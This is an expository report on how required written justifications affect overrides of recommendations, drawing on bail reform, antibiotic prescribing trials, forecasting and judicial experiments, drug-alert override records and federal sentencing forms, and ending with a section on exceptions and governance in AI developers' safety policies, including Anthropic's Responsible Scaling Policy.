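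Kentucky legislators have since proposed stricter requirements in a bill, the Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to pretrial release* (2015). It would have required a written finding with "reasons specific to the defendant" before a judge could treat someone as a flight risk or a danger. It would also have required clear and convincing evidence, a high standard of proof. The legislature doesn't appear to have adopted the wording about specific reasons. In January 2025, the provision on written orders in the Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Pretrial release and bail options of verified and eligible defendant* still required only "the reasons".

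The Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to pretrial release* (2025), a bill for the 2026 session, proposed replacing explanations given by phone with written ones. Pretrial officers would release most low- and moderate-risk people facing lesser charges without asking a judge. Anyone a judge detained would get a hearing within five days, with a lawyer. A judge who then ordered further detention would have to write findings of fact and a statement of reasons.

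## Randomized trials and experiments on required justifications

A randomized trial can give everyone the same guideline and require only some people to justify departing from it. This isolates the effect of requiring a reason, which Kentucky's reform could not do. A trial in US primary care came close to this design and found that clinicians who had to justify prescribing antibiotics prescribed fewer of them.

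### The antibiotic trial

Viruses cause most colds, bronchitis and flu, and antibiotics don't work against viruses. Guidelines therefore advise against antibiotics for these diagnoses, so a clinician who prescribes one is making a permissive override, as with a drug alert. (The clinician may see it as the cautious choice, in case the infection is bacterial.)

The trial, called BEARI, involved 248 clinicians in 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. All of them received education on the guidelines. The researchers then randomly assigned each practice to use none, one, two or all three of the following measures for 18 months:

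- **Justification:** clinicians had to explain an antibiotic prescription that went against the guideline.
- **Suggested alternatives:** the software offered other treatments.
- **Peer comparison:** clinicians received emails comparing their prescribing with that of colleagues who prescribed the fewest unnecessary antibiotics.

The trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, describes the justification screen. When a clinician ordered an antibiotic for one of these diagnoses, an alert summarized the guideline. Clinicians who still wanted to prescribe were asked to tick a box and "write your reason for doing so". They had to type the reason because the screen had no preset reasons to choose from.

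The alert warned that the reason would go into the patient's medical record, where other clinicians could see it. If the clinician typed nothing, the sentence "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given" would appear in the record instead. A clinician who canceled the order didn't have to explain anything, and no such note appeared.

Since the guideline advised against an antibiotic at every visit counted here, the prescribing rate is also the override rate:

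| Group | Override rate at the start | Override rate at month 18 | Change relative to controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls (education only) | 24.1% | 13.1% | n/a |
| Justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | −7.0 points |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | −5.2 points |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | −5.0 points (not significant) |

The rate fell by 18 percentage points in the justification group and by 11 points in the control group. If the justification group had improved only as much as the controls, it would have ended at about 12% instead of 5.2%, so the screen seems to have prevented more than half of the overrides that would otherwise have occurred.

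Peer comparison reduced overrides about as much as required justification did, although clinicians in that group didn't have to write anything. The 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily, running from 2.9 to 9.1 points for justification and from 1.6 to 6.9 for peer comparison.

### Fewer overrides, better ones or different diagnoses

Clinicians in the trial made fewer overrides, and most of the ones they dropped were probably mistakes. The researchers had excluded patients with other illnesses or infections that could justify an antibiotic, so the guideline was right for nearly everyone left, and almost any reduction in overrides was an improvement. The result is weaker evidence about bail or child protection, where a larger share of overrides may be correct and the same screen could discourage those too.

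The prescribing rates also don't show whether clinicians kept the right overrides. The remaining 5.2% may have gone to the patients most likely to benefit, or to patients whose clinicians didn't mind writing a justification.

A fall in overrides could also be misleading if clinicians changed the diagnosis they entered. The alert depended on that entry, so a clinician who wrote "sinusitis" instead of "bronchitis" could prescribe an antibiotic that the guidelines might allow. The loan officers who altered applicants' debts got around their bank's rule similarly.

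Persell, Doctor and colleagues (2016), in *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, looked for signs that clinicians were relabeling patients in a smaller pilot of the same three measures and found none. Diagnoses that don't call for antibiotics rose from 26% to 29% of the respiratory visits in the study, whereas relabeling should have made them rarer. Antibiotic prescribing across all these visits also fell, from 38.7% to 24.2%, which relabeling alone wouldn't cause.

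This evidence is only partly reassuring, because the justification screen had no detectable effect in the pilot. If the screen didn't influence clinicians, they had little reason to evade it. In the larger trial, the number of visits with these diagnoses rose from 14,753 in the 18 months before the measures to 16,959 in the 18 months after they began. This increase is also evidence against widespread relabeling, but the totals combine all the groups and could hide some relabeling in the justification group.

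A screen like this can also do harm if it stops a clinician from prescribing an antibiotic the patient needs. In the pilot, a doctor checked for this by reviewing the records of patients who came back within 30 days with a bacterial respiratory infection. The doctor judged whether an antibiotic at the first visit might have helped, without knowing which measures the clinician had been assigned. An independent safety board reviewed these cases during the study, which ran for its full year.

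Some mistaken decisions to follow the guideline show up as return visits, but this check misses patients who recover slowly at home or go to a different clinic.

### The pilot that found no effect

The pilot took place in one large Chicago clinic from February 2012 to January 2013. Its 28 clinicians each received a random combination of the three measures. Prescribing for the unsuitable diagnoses fell from 24.7% of visits to 5.2%, but it fell with or without the justification screen:

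| Clinicians | Year before | Year of the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| With the justification screen | 22.2% | 4.7% |
| Without it | 29.4% | 5.9% |

After adjustment for the other measures and for each clinician's earlier prescribing, the odds of an antibiotic prescription were almost identical with and without the screen (odds ratio 0.98). The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.42 to 2.29, so the screen could have more than halved the odds or more than doubled them. Clinicians prescribed only 46 antibiotics for these diagnoses during the year, which left few prescriptions to compare.

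Persell and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have prescribed less because they knew researchers were watching, or because colleagues in different groups talked to each other. BEARI, the later trial, reduced the problem of contact between groups by assigning whole practices to the same measures. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a review comparing the two trials' results, notes that BEARI was also better able to detect an effect.

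The pilot still gives some reason for caution about requiring justifications. Across all respiratory diagnoses, suggested alternatives and peer comparison each reduced the odds of an antibiotic prescription by more than a quarter, while the justification screen made no clear difference.

### After the screen disappeared

Most of the benefit of justification disappeared within a year of the end of the trial. Researchers followed the BEARI clinicians for another 12 months and 7,489 visits, according to CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*. USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work* gives the prescribing rates, which start from slightly different figures than the trial's final ones:

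| Group | End of the trial | A year later | Gap with controls at the end | Gap a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 14% | 12% | n/a | n/a |
| Justification | 6.1% | 10.2% | 7.9 points | 1.8 points |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% | 9.2 points | 5.7 points |

The justification group lost about three-quarters of its advantage over the controls, and the peer comparison group lost a little over a third. The justification screen seems to have worked mainly while it was in place. If writing reasons had taught clinicians to judge respiratory infections better, more of the improvement should have lasted. Jeffrey Linder, who led the follow-up, suggested that clinics might keep the measures permanently because they cost relatively little.

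The effect of peer comparison can fade as well. *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* covers 260,900 visits to 29 practices that had combined education with feedback comparing clinicians with their peers. Antibiotic prescribing fell from 35.2% of visits to 23.0% during the program, then rose to 28.9% in the 14 months after the feedback stopped. The practices lost about half of the improvement, but the study had no control group, so other changes over time could explain some of the rise and fall.

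### Forecasters who had to give a reason

Businesses often use software to predict sales and let staff change the result. In *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (2000), the management scientist Paul Goodwin tested three ways to discourage unnecessary changes. One made the statistical forecast the default, so people had to ask to change it. Another required them to record a reason for each change. The third had them enter the size of the adjustment instead of a new forecast.

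The first two methods made forecasts more accurate, while the third was less successful. The experiment had 48 participants. The table compares those who had no special instructions with those who had to pick a reason from a list:

| Forecasts | Share changed | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 85% | 10% |
| Reason required | 35% | 3.6% |
| Statistical forecast left alone | 0% | 2.8% |

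Requiring a reason removed most of the error that people's changes had added, but people would have done even better by never changing the forecast. The lower error doesn't prove that the remaining changes were better than before, because when people leave 65% of forecasts alone, the median error will usually be close to that of the statistical forecast, even if the other 35% are poor.

People made fewer than half as many changes when they had to pick a reason, even though picking one takes very little effort. They also made fewer changes when they had to ask for a change without giving a reason. Many of the original changes were probably casual, and people dropped them at the first small obstacle. A judge who firmly believes that a defendant is dangerous is unlikely to give up so easily, which may be why so many overrides remained in Kentucky, where judges gave brief spoken reasons.

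Casual changes are also a problem in real companies. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies based in Britain. On average, staff changed 75% of the statistical forecasts. Small changes made little difference or slightly reduced accuracy, while large ones tended to help.

Fildes and Goodwin think that large changes did better because they take "some nerve". A senior manager may ask questions if a big change goes badly, so staff make one only when they have a good reason, such as reliable news about a coming event. This suggests that expecting questions can lead staff to make better overrides as well as fewer. Large changes may also help because staff make them when the statistical forecast is obviously far off.

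At three of the companies, staff's changes to sales forecasts improved accuracy on average, unlike in Goodwin's experiment. But more than a third of upward changes went in the wrong direction, and it seems this was usually because staff were too optimistic about sales. Allowing only downward changes would have improved accuracy much more than allowing both did.

The fourth company, a retailer, shows how a recorded reason could explain overrides that look terrible. Upward changes there raised the average error from 32% to 65%. The software forecast the most likely level of sales, but the staff had often been estimating how much stock would keep the shop from running out, which is a higher number. Like the judge who detained Molchor and Rios to prevent deportation before trial, they were pursuing a goal that the software's prediction didn't address.

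Fildes and Goodwin advise companies to record an explicit reason for every change to a forecast. In their survey of forecasters, 69% of companies claimed to do this, but none of the four companies they observed collected the reasons effectively.

### Judges who wrote before deciding

Writing reasons can also help people ignore something irrelevant, at least if they write them before they decide. *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu, 2018) tested this with 145 serving judges in China. The judges read about a woman who drove after three robbers to get her money back and hit their motorcycle, killing one of them. The judges had to decide whether she had acted in lawful self-defense or was guilty of manslaughter.

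Some judges also read that the stolen money was a bribe that the woman, a government official, had solicited that day. Another court would deal with the bribe, so it should have made no difference here. Some judges decided immediately, some wrote their reasons first, and some had to wait a minute before they could decide. The table shows the average sentence, counting acquittals as zero:

| Procedure | Told about the bribe | Not told | Difference |
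|---|---|---|---|
| Decided immediately | 2.04 years | 0.74 years | 1.30 years |
| Wrote reasons first | 0.96 years | 0.62 years | 0.34 years |
| Waited one minute | 0.98 years | 0.65 years | 0.33 years |

Judges who wrote reasons first were much less influenced by the bribe. Waiting had nearly the same effect, so the benefit probably came from thinking longer rather than from writing. The groups were small, though, and the effect of writing was only marginally significant (*p* < 0.1).

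In a second case, some judges learned that a thief had recently been released from prison after an earlier theft, which Chinese law treats as grounds for a longer sentence. Learning this added about a year to the average sentence, whichever procedure the judges followed. Writing therefore seems to have reduced the effect of an irrelevant fact without making judges ignore a relevant one. This result is closer to an improvement in decisions than to a reduction in departures, although these judges had no recommendation to override.

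Another experiment with Chinese judges compared writing reasons before and after the decision. The judges chose whether a poor person who had harmed someone should pay full or reduced compensation. Those who wrote their reasons first ordered full compensation in 24 of 37 cases (65%), compared with 14 of 44 (32%) for those who decided first. Judges who wrote first were also less confident in their decisions, by 13 percentage points on average.

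This fits the earlier finding by Tetlock and colleagues that people are more self-critical before they commit to a position. It also suggests that the timing of a form can change what people decide, not just how they defend it. It doesn't show which group decided better, because a reduced payment may have been a reasonable response to the person's poverty.

The same research program tested whether an audience affects judges' decisions. About 50 judges decided whether an insurer had to pay after a man died jumping into a river, and some of them expected others to read and discuss their reasoning. That expectation had no clear effect on the amount they awarded. But the test was too small to rule out a substantial effect, and the judges had little reputation at stake because their names were kept out of the discussion.

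Liu also found that judges' biases got stronger when they delegated the writing of reasons, as some do to law clerks. If the benefit comes from the decision-maker stopping to think, it is lost when someone else drafts the reason. An assistant's job may be to find the best defense of a decision the judge has already made. Judges can also do this themselves. In the experiments in Liu and Li's *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (2019), judges under improper influence used a range of legal arguments to justify the result.

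### An alert that nearly blocked the override

Making an override very difficult can prevent many mistakes but still harm the few patients who need an exception. Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania led a trial of an alert about a dangerous drug combination, the blood thinner warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, got what Penn Medicine calls a "nearly hard stop" when they ordered one drug for a patient already taking the other. The rest got only a warning. According to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, 1,981 doctors and nurse practitioners took part.

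| | Near-block | Warning only |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 194 | 148 |
| Clinician didn't reorder the drug within 10 minutes | 111 (57%) | 20 (14%) |
| Clinician reordered it | 83 (43%) | 128 (86%) |

The near-block halved the override rate. But four patients in that group had to wait for a drug they needed immediately, two for warfarin and two for the antibiotic. The delays lasted up to three days, and the university's review board stopped the trial after six months.

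Accounts differ on whether the delays did any lasting damage. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four patients suffered harm, while Strom told the *Wall Street Journal* that the alert "actually hurt people", according to Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?*

Clinicians facing the near-block changed their decisions after 111 alerts. At the other clinicians' rate, they would have done so after about 26, so the near-block accounted for roughly 85 of the changes. At least four of those 85 led to a harmful or risky delay. If the other 81 were all correct, the near-block did more good than harm as long as a delay was less than about 20 times as bad as giving the two drugs together.

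That estimate favors the alert, because the trial counted any order that a clinician dropped for 10 minutes as a success, even if the patient needed it. The review board also had to consider that an alternative might prevent most of the same mistakes without the delays. For example, a hospital could let clinicians prescribe immediately in an emergency and explain afterwards. They would no longer have to think through their reasons first, but in an emergency the delay may do more harm than the extra thought would prevent.

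### Comparing the designs

The experiments differ in how much effort an override takes, who will read the reason, and what happens if the person does nothing further:

| Design | Effort needed to override | Expected reader | If the person does nothing further | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic justification | Type a reason or accept an embarrassing note | Other clinicians | The prescription stands, and the record notes that it has no justification | Fewer overrides |
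| Peer comparison | None | No written reason | n/a | Fewer overrides |
| Sales forecast, explicit request | Ask to change it | No written reason | The statistical forecast stands | More accurate forecasts |
| Sales forecast, recorded reason | Pick a reason | Researchers | n/a | Fewer changes, more accurate forecasts |
| Chinese judges | Write before any decision | Researchers | n/a | Less bias |
| Near-blocking drug alert | Very high | No written reason | The order doesn't go through | Half as many overrides, some harmful delays |

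Goodwin's forecasters and the near-blocking alert provide the clearest evidence that effort reduces overrides. In both cases, people overrode less when overriding became harder, even when they didn't have to write a reason. Neither result shows that people became better at choosing which recommendations to reject.

The antibiotic screen probably worked partly because clinicians expected colleagues to read their justifications. They could leave the box empty, but colleagues would then see that the prescription had no justification, so skipping it could be embarrassing. The success of peer comparison also suggests that clinicians care how their prescribing looks to others, though those emails may have worked simply by telling them that they prescribed more than their colleagues.

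The screen also reminded clinicians of the guideline each time, which could have reduced prescribing on its own. BEARI didn't test the reminder separately. A trial could separate the effects by showing every clinician the same reminder and randomly varying whether they had to write a reason and whether colleagues could read it.

The evidence for self-checking is strongest in the experiments with Chinese judges and with students who had to explain every response to an AI suggestion. Participants in both had to write reasons whichever way they decided, so they couldn't avoid the work by following a recommendation. The antibiotic screen, by contrast, appeared only after a clinician had ordered the drug, and canceling the order was the easiest way to avoid writing a reason. An institution that wants better overrides, and not just fewer, could copy the judge and student experiments by asking for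 a short reason before each decision, even when people intend to follow the recommendation. This would take more time, so it makes most sense where cases are few and mistakes are serious.

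## What people write and say when they override

Researchers have compared some of the written reasons required for overrides with what people did. In many records, the person left the reason blank, wrote something too general to be informative, or made a promise they didn't keep, even when the override was sound. In interviews, people also admit to motives they would be unlikely to put on a form, such as fear of blame.

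### Clinicians' reasons and the patient's chart

At the Boston primary care practices in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, clinicians had to pick a reason from a list before they could override a serious drug-interaction alert. The most common choice, for 44% of 496 overrides, was "Will monitor as recommended", which usually meant ordering a test later. Reviewers checked the charts for the 338 overrides that they had judged appropriate in an initial screening:

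| Reason selected | What reviewers looked for | How often they found it |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | The right test, ordered in time | 43 of 121 (36%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | A suitable dose change or monitoring | 21 of 35 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | Enough time on the newer drug | 63 of 78 (81%) |
| Other, with no explanation | A possible reason in the notes | 70 of 80 (88%) |

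The unexplained overrides came out best, but they were also held to the easiest standard. A reviewer only had to find a possible reason in the notes, whereas a promise to monitor counted only if the clinician ordered a particular test by a deadline, such as three weeks for a blood-clotting test. If the clinician didn't order the test, the patient went without the safeguard used to justify the prescription, though that doesn't prove the prescription was a mistake.

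The study's figures imply that staff physicians, the more senior doctors, did what their override reasons indicated about 47% of the time, compared with 75% for other prescribers. The sample covered only frequent overriders, so other clinicians may follow through more often.

Many hospitals' lists of override reasons include promises like these. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found that many of the available reasons referred to a future action, which the clinician then had to remember to take. Other reasons left the matter to a colleague, who often couldn't see which reason the clinician had selected. At a Saudi hospital described in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, promises to monitor the patient or adjust the dose made up 60%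 of the reasons for 6,551 overrides.

The largest of these records comes from two hospitals in Riyadh, where staff overrode 4.2 million alerts between June 2015 and December 2017. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) found that staff chose "Physician Approved Override" for 43% of the overrides and "No Overridden Reason Selected" for another 38%. So about four in five overrides had no useful explanation. Staff also typed 13,461 comments, but 68% were nonsense such as "Gjgfh".

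Pharmacists nevertheless judged 244 of 307 overrides (79%) in a sample to be appropriate, so people often made a good decision but gave a worthless reason for it. The sample included many rare types of alert, and the pharmacists didn't compare overrides that had a proper reason with those that didn't, so the explained ones may have been better. The software produced 323 alerts for every 100 medicines ordered for inpatients, and few people would write thoughtful replies at that rate.

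### Choosing from a list or typing a reason

A specific reason can be wrong too. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (Rehr, Wong and colleagues, 2018) examined 93 intensive care overrides for which clinicians had selected "Inaccurate warning". Reviewers agreed with 40 of the 48 overrides of allergy alerts and 21 of the 30 for dose alerts, but none of the 15 for drug-interaction alerts.

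All 15 interaction alerts that clinicians had coded as faulty described a real risk, although the reviewers counted even rare risks. Counting the codes would therefore overstate the number of faulty alerts. The clinicians may have meant that the risk was acceptable because intensive care staff watch patients closely. The list of reasons had better options for saying this, including "Benefit outweighs risk" and "Will monitor", but clinicians who picked a listed reason couldn't add a comment.

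Free text can capture reasons that a list leaves out. The blood pressure alert in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* had no option for disagreeing with the advice, but disagreement was a common theme in the 98 comments clinicians typed. Other clinicians wrote that the patient couldn't tolerate the drug or that another doctor was responsible.

But most people skip the text box. The Boston clinicians who selected "Other" wrote an explanation in only 18 of 98 cases. Better lists may help more, since Rehr and colleagues cite research in which customizing the options increased the rate of appropriate responses by about 12%. A short list written for the specific alert, with an optional comment box, would probably work better than either alone, but these records don't compare the two formats for the same alert.

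Russ, Chen and colleagues (2015) note in *Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts* that prescribers' reasons for overriding alerts are frequently ambiguous to the pharmacists who review their orders.

### Comments that revealed broken alerts

Override comments can help the people who maintain the software, even when they reveal little about the clinician's judgment. At Partners HealthCare in Boston, a student reviewing overrides happened to notice some odd comments. Staff eventually traced five malfunctions by reading such comments, according to Healthcare IT News' *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors*.

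In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues then searched the comments systematically, partly by looking for words that suggest an irritated writer. They found malfunctions in 26% of all alert rules in use. That figure seems to include some rules that worked but could be better, because Extract Systems' *Identifying broken clinical decision support alerts using natural language processing* reports that 62 of the 120 rules examined were broken and another 13 needed improvement.

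Ranking the rules by number of comments was worse than random at finding the broken ones, so the wording of the comments was more useful than their number. Partners began reading comments every day to find and fix faulty alerts.

*Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) describes an alert that advised doctors to give insulin to emergency patients. Doctors often overrode it with comments such as "patient is already on insulin". Researchers investigated and found an error in the alert's logic that made it miss some earlier doses. If the doctors had only been able to select "Not appropriate", the record would have shown that they disagreed with the alert but not where to look for the fault.

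Vanderbilt University Medical Center collected 85,886 comments in a year, which would take a long time to read, so Liu and colleagues used GPT-4, a language model, to summarize 3,919 comments about eight alerts. Five experts rated its summaries as more complete than those of two physicians (3.4 against 2.7 out of 5) and equally accurate. Reading time is therefore a weaker excuse for ignoring comments than it used to be.

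Someone still has to act on what the comments reveal. In the intensive care study, clinicians correctly rejected 40 allergy alerts as inaccurate, but only one patient's allergy record was corrected during the stay. For most of the others, the same false alert would probably appear the next time a doctor ordered the drug.

Overrides sometimes rise for reasons outside the software. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a sudden rise in overrides of a Mayo Clinic alert about isolating infectious patients. Staff couldn't find the cause in their dashboards, and technical staff found no error in the alert's logic. Interviews pointed to a hospital policy change at about the same time, the end of universal masking for COVID-19.

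### What federal judges enter on the form

US federal judges must give specific written reasons when they sentence someone outside the range of months in the sentencing guidelines. They use U.S. Courts' *Statement of Reasons* (2025), a form with about 50 boxes for explaining such a sentence. Only six of the boxes include a prompt for details, although judges can write more in a separate section.

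The public can't see the form, in part because it may reveal that a defendant helped the government (Clausen, 2011, *Your Honor, May I Have That in Writing?*). Its readers include appeals courts, prison officials and the Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission received forms for 98% of the 66,662 cases in fiscal year 2025, according to its *2025 Sourcebook of Federal Sentencing Statistics*. One district, Western Texas, accounted for 1,128 of the 1,424 missing forms.

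Judges departed from the range in two ways: by using exceptions in the guidelines themselves, or by relying on broader sentencing law, which lawyers call a variance. Variances occurred in 31% of cases, and most were downward. The table combines the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Reasons Given by Sentencing Courts for Downward Variances from the Guideline Range* with the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Reasons Given by Sentencing Courts for Upward Variances from the Guideline Range*, and shows how often judges cited each reason:

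| Reason | 17,687 sentences below the range | 2,890 sentences above the range |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant's history and characteristics | 68% | 64% |
| Seriousness of the offense, respect for the law, just punishment | 46% | 84% |
| Deterrence | 40% | 73% |
| Protecting the public | 28% | 66% |
| Family ties and responsibilities | 25% | 12% |

Judges used the same general reasons to justify both shorter and longer sentences. "Deterrence" could explain a shorter sentence if the judge thought the defendant needed less of it than the guidelines assumed, but a ticked box doesn't record that reasoning. The agency couldn't determine some of the reasons in 6% of downward variances and 3% of upward ones. Those figures exclude forms where every reason was clear but could have applied to almost any defendant.

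Judges gave an average of 5.6 reasons for each downward variance, so it is hard to tell which reason was decisive. The one-line reason for detaining Molchor and Rios was more useful to a reviewer.

A judge may have explained the sentence much better in court than on the form, so the form is poor evidence of how carefully the judge thought about the case. But it limits what the Sentencing Commission can learn about why judges reject its ranges.

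### When judges give no written reason

Clausen found that most appeals courts upheld sentences outside the range even when the judge hadn't given the required written reasons, as long as they could find a reasonable basis in the hearing transcript. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, upheld one such sentence even though the judge had relied on a "gut feeling" about the defendant.

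Appeals courts often upheld the sentence and then sent the case back so the judge could write the missing reasons, when writing them could no longer change the sentence. Some defendants stopped objecting because they had nothing to gain. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., was stricter, and in 2008 it threw out a sentence because the written reasons were missing.

Appeals courts sometimes object to a blank form. In a later case published by FindLaw, an appeals court criticized a judge who had sentenced someone to 36 months more than the guidelines advised but had neither filled in the section on variances nor explained the sentence in court.

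The form can also encourage judges not to explain. In *United States v. Pruitt* (2016, text on FindLaw), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld a sentence but asked for changes to the form, which had a box that invited judges to stay within the range simply because they saw no reason to leave it. The 2025 version has no such wording. The court was concerned about judges who followed the recommendation, not those who overrode it.

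Recent figures on how often appeals courts overturn a sentence for lack of an explanation are hard to find. In 2024 the Sentencing Commission stopped reporting which reasonableness issues were involved when a sentence was overturned.

### What people say in interviews

Pretrial officers have described motives for overriding that would look bad in a written justification. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in or around the US pretrial system, most of them in Virginia. Officers there can override the risk tool's recommendation if they write a short justification for the court.

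Some officers said they opposed release for people charged with rape or child sexual abuse because of how it would look, even if the tool recommended release. One said, "I don't want it to come back on me", and preferred to leave that decision to the judge. This is more direct evidence of blame avoidance than the bail statistics, because the officer stated the motive.

Other officers were trying to prevent different outcomes from the ones the tool predicts, which are missed court dates and new arrests. One recommended jail for homeless people who used heroin every day, fearing that they would die of an overdose if released.

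Riley didn't compare the interviews with the officers' written justifications, so some officers may have been just as frank on paper. But a judge couldn't accept fear of blame as an argument, so an officer with that motive would probably write about the seriousness of the charge instead. That written reason could be fluent and accurate without being the real reason for the override. In interviews, too, officers may misremember their motives or make them sound better.

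Officers also influenced decisions without recording an override. Under Virginia's guidelines, officers should override no more than 15% of recommendations, but they can get around the limit by describing aggravating or mitigating facts to the court without a formal override. One officer admitted changing the answers about employment and drug use for people near the cut-off to see whether the recommendation changed, much as loan officers did with income and debts. An audit of written override reasons would miss both practices.

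It would also miss people who never look at the tool. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania about a sentencing tool that advised judges when to order more information about a defendant. Judges routinely ignored it. Some didn't know where to find the recommendation, and one wondered if it would arrive as "a winter weather alert". Others said the extra reports, which could take 60 days, told them little they couldn't learn by talking to the defendant.

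Most of the judges also worried about racial bias and dehumanization, but Pruss found that these were secondary reasons for ignoring the tool. Asking the judges for better written reasons would do little to make the tool more useful. More than half said they would have preferred other information, such as which treatments work best for defendants who use drugs.

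## Where AI developers' safety policies leave room for exceptions

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which risks it tests its models for and what it does when it finds them. Most frameworks deal with catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. By early 2026, 11 other companies had adopted something similar, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organization GovAI. AI developers write their own rules, decide when those rules apply and can change them, whereas judges and loan officers apply rules that someone else wrote.

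A developer can use this discretion by making an exception, an amendment or a judgment call. Suppose a framework forbids releasing a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon unless a certain safeguard is in place, and the safeguard isn't ready. The developer can make an exception and release the model anyway, amend the framework to drop the safeguard, or judge that the model wouldn't really help a novice, so the rule doesn't apply.

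A developer can make the same model public by granting an exception to its safety policy, amending the policy, or making a judgment call under it, but only the exception looks like an override. An amendment resembles the US immigration agency's decision to stop its tool from recommending release from detention, which changed what counted as an override. A judgment call can resemble what loan officers did when they altered a customer's debt figures to get an application past the cut-off.

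### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the dangers the company considered, its test results and its safeguards, and explains whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risk. Staff experts draft the report and colleagues criticize it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with the company's plans.

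The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who choose some of the directors, normally receive the report after this approval. They must also approve it if "marginal risk", the danger that Anthropic's models add to what other companies' models already pose, plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. A decision justified by what rivals are already doing therefore needs approval from more people than one justified by the model's safety. But the Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy, and so may decide whether their own approval is enough.

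Some of the hardest judgment calls concern a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic has revised its definition twice since February 2026. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also considers the threshold crossed if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

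Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If a year's normal progress equals a 9-fold increase in computing power, the doubled rate would be 81-fold (9 × 9). To apply this test, Anthropic has to estimate how fast the field would be moving without much help from AI. The company acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize."

An outside review is compulsory if a report covers a model past this threshold and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can each declare that a report omits such information. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request a review of any report. It must approve the reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there.

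Reviewers see almost everything and can publish their criticisms, but they can't block a decision. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days, so the comments may arrive after the company has decided. At least 200 employees also see the full report. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy was to give the full report to all staff with ordinary security clearance, who now get a version with a few omissions.

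Anthropic's policy allows exceptions to the safeguards that a Risk Report describes. The company must either follow the description or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", usually in the next report, which can come months after the deviation. It should make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk, but this doesn't apply to temporary ones. In the experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, people who wrote after taking a position mostly defended it, so explanations written after a deviation may do little to improve the original decision.

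Anthropic employees can report a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously if they wish, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who doesn't answer to that officer. They can take a complaint about the officer to a board member. The company must investigate, record its findings and update the board every quarter. If it confirms a breach that poses a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly, but it can choose whether to tell the public. In February 2026 Anthropic also introduced a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a violation. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

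Amending the policy takes fewer steps than issuing a Risk Report. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust, which has no veto. Anthropic must publish the new text and a log of what changed by the day the amendment takes effect. It doesn't have to give reasons, but it often does. It amended the policy four times in the four and a half months after version 3.0 took effect in February 2026. Some of these changes made the policy stricter, for example by giving the trust new powers.

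### Promises that depend on rivals

Two of Anthropic's promises could require it to delay a highly capable model, meaning one past the AI research threshold. Both depend on what its rivals are doing:

| Situation | Evidence needed | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay if necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and no rival will soon | Clear | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
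| Every rival that has, or will soon have, such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained | Strong | To match or exceed the rivals' overall safety | Yes |
| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Strong | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Anthropic concedes that it often won't know enough to tell whether a situation applies and will have to use its best judgment. If several companies are close together and one of them is careless, neither promise to delay applies. Anthropic can still be more cautious than its promises require, and since April 2026 its policy has stated explicitly that the company may pause in other circumstances.

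### How version 3.0 replaced commitments with reports

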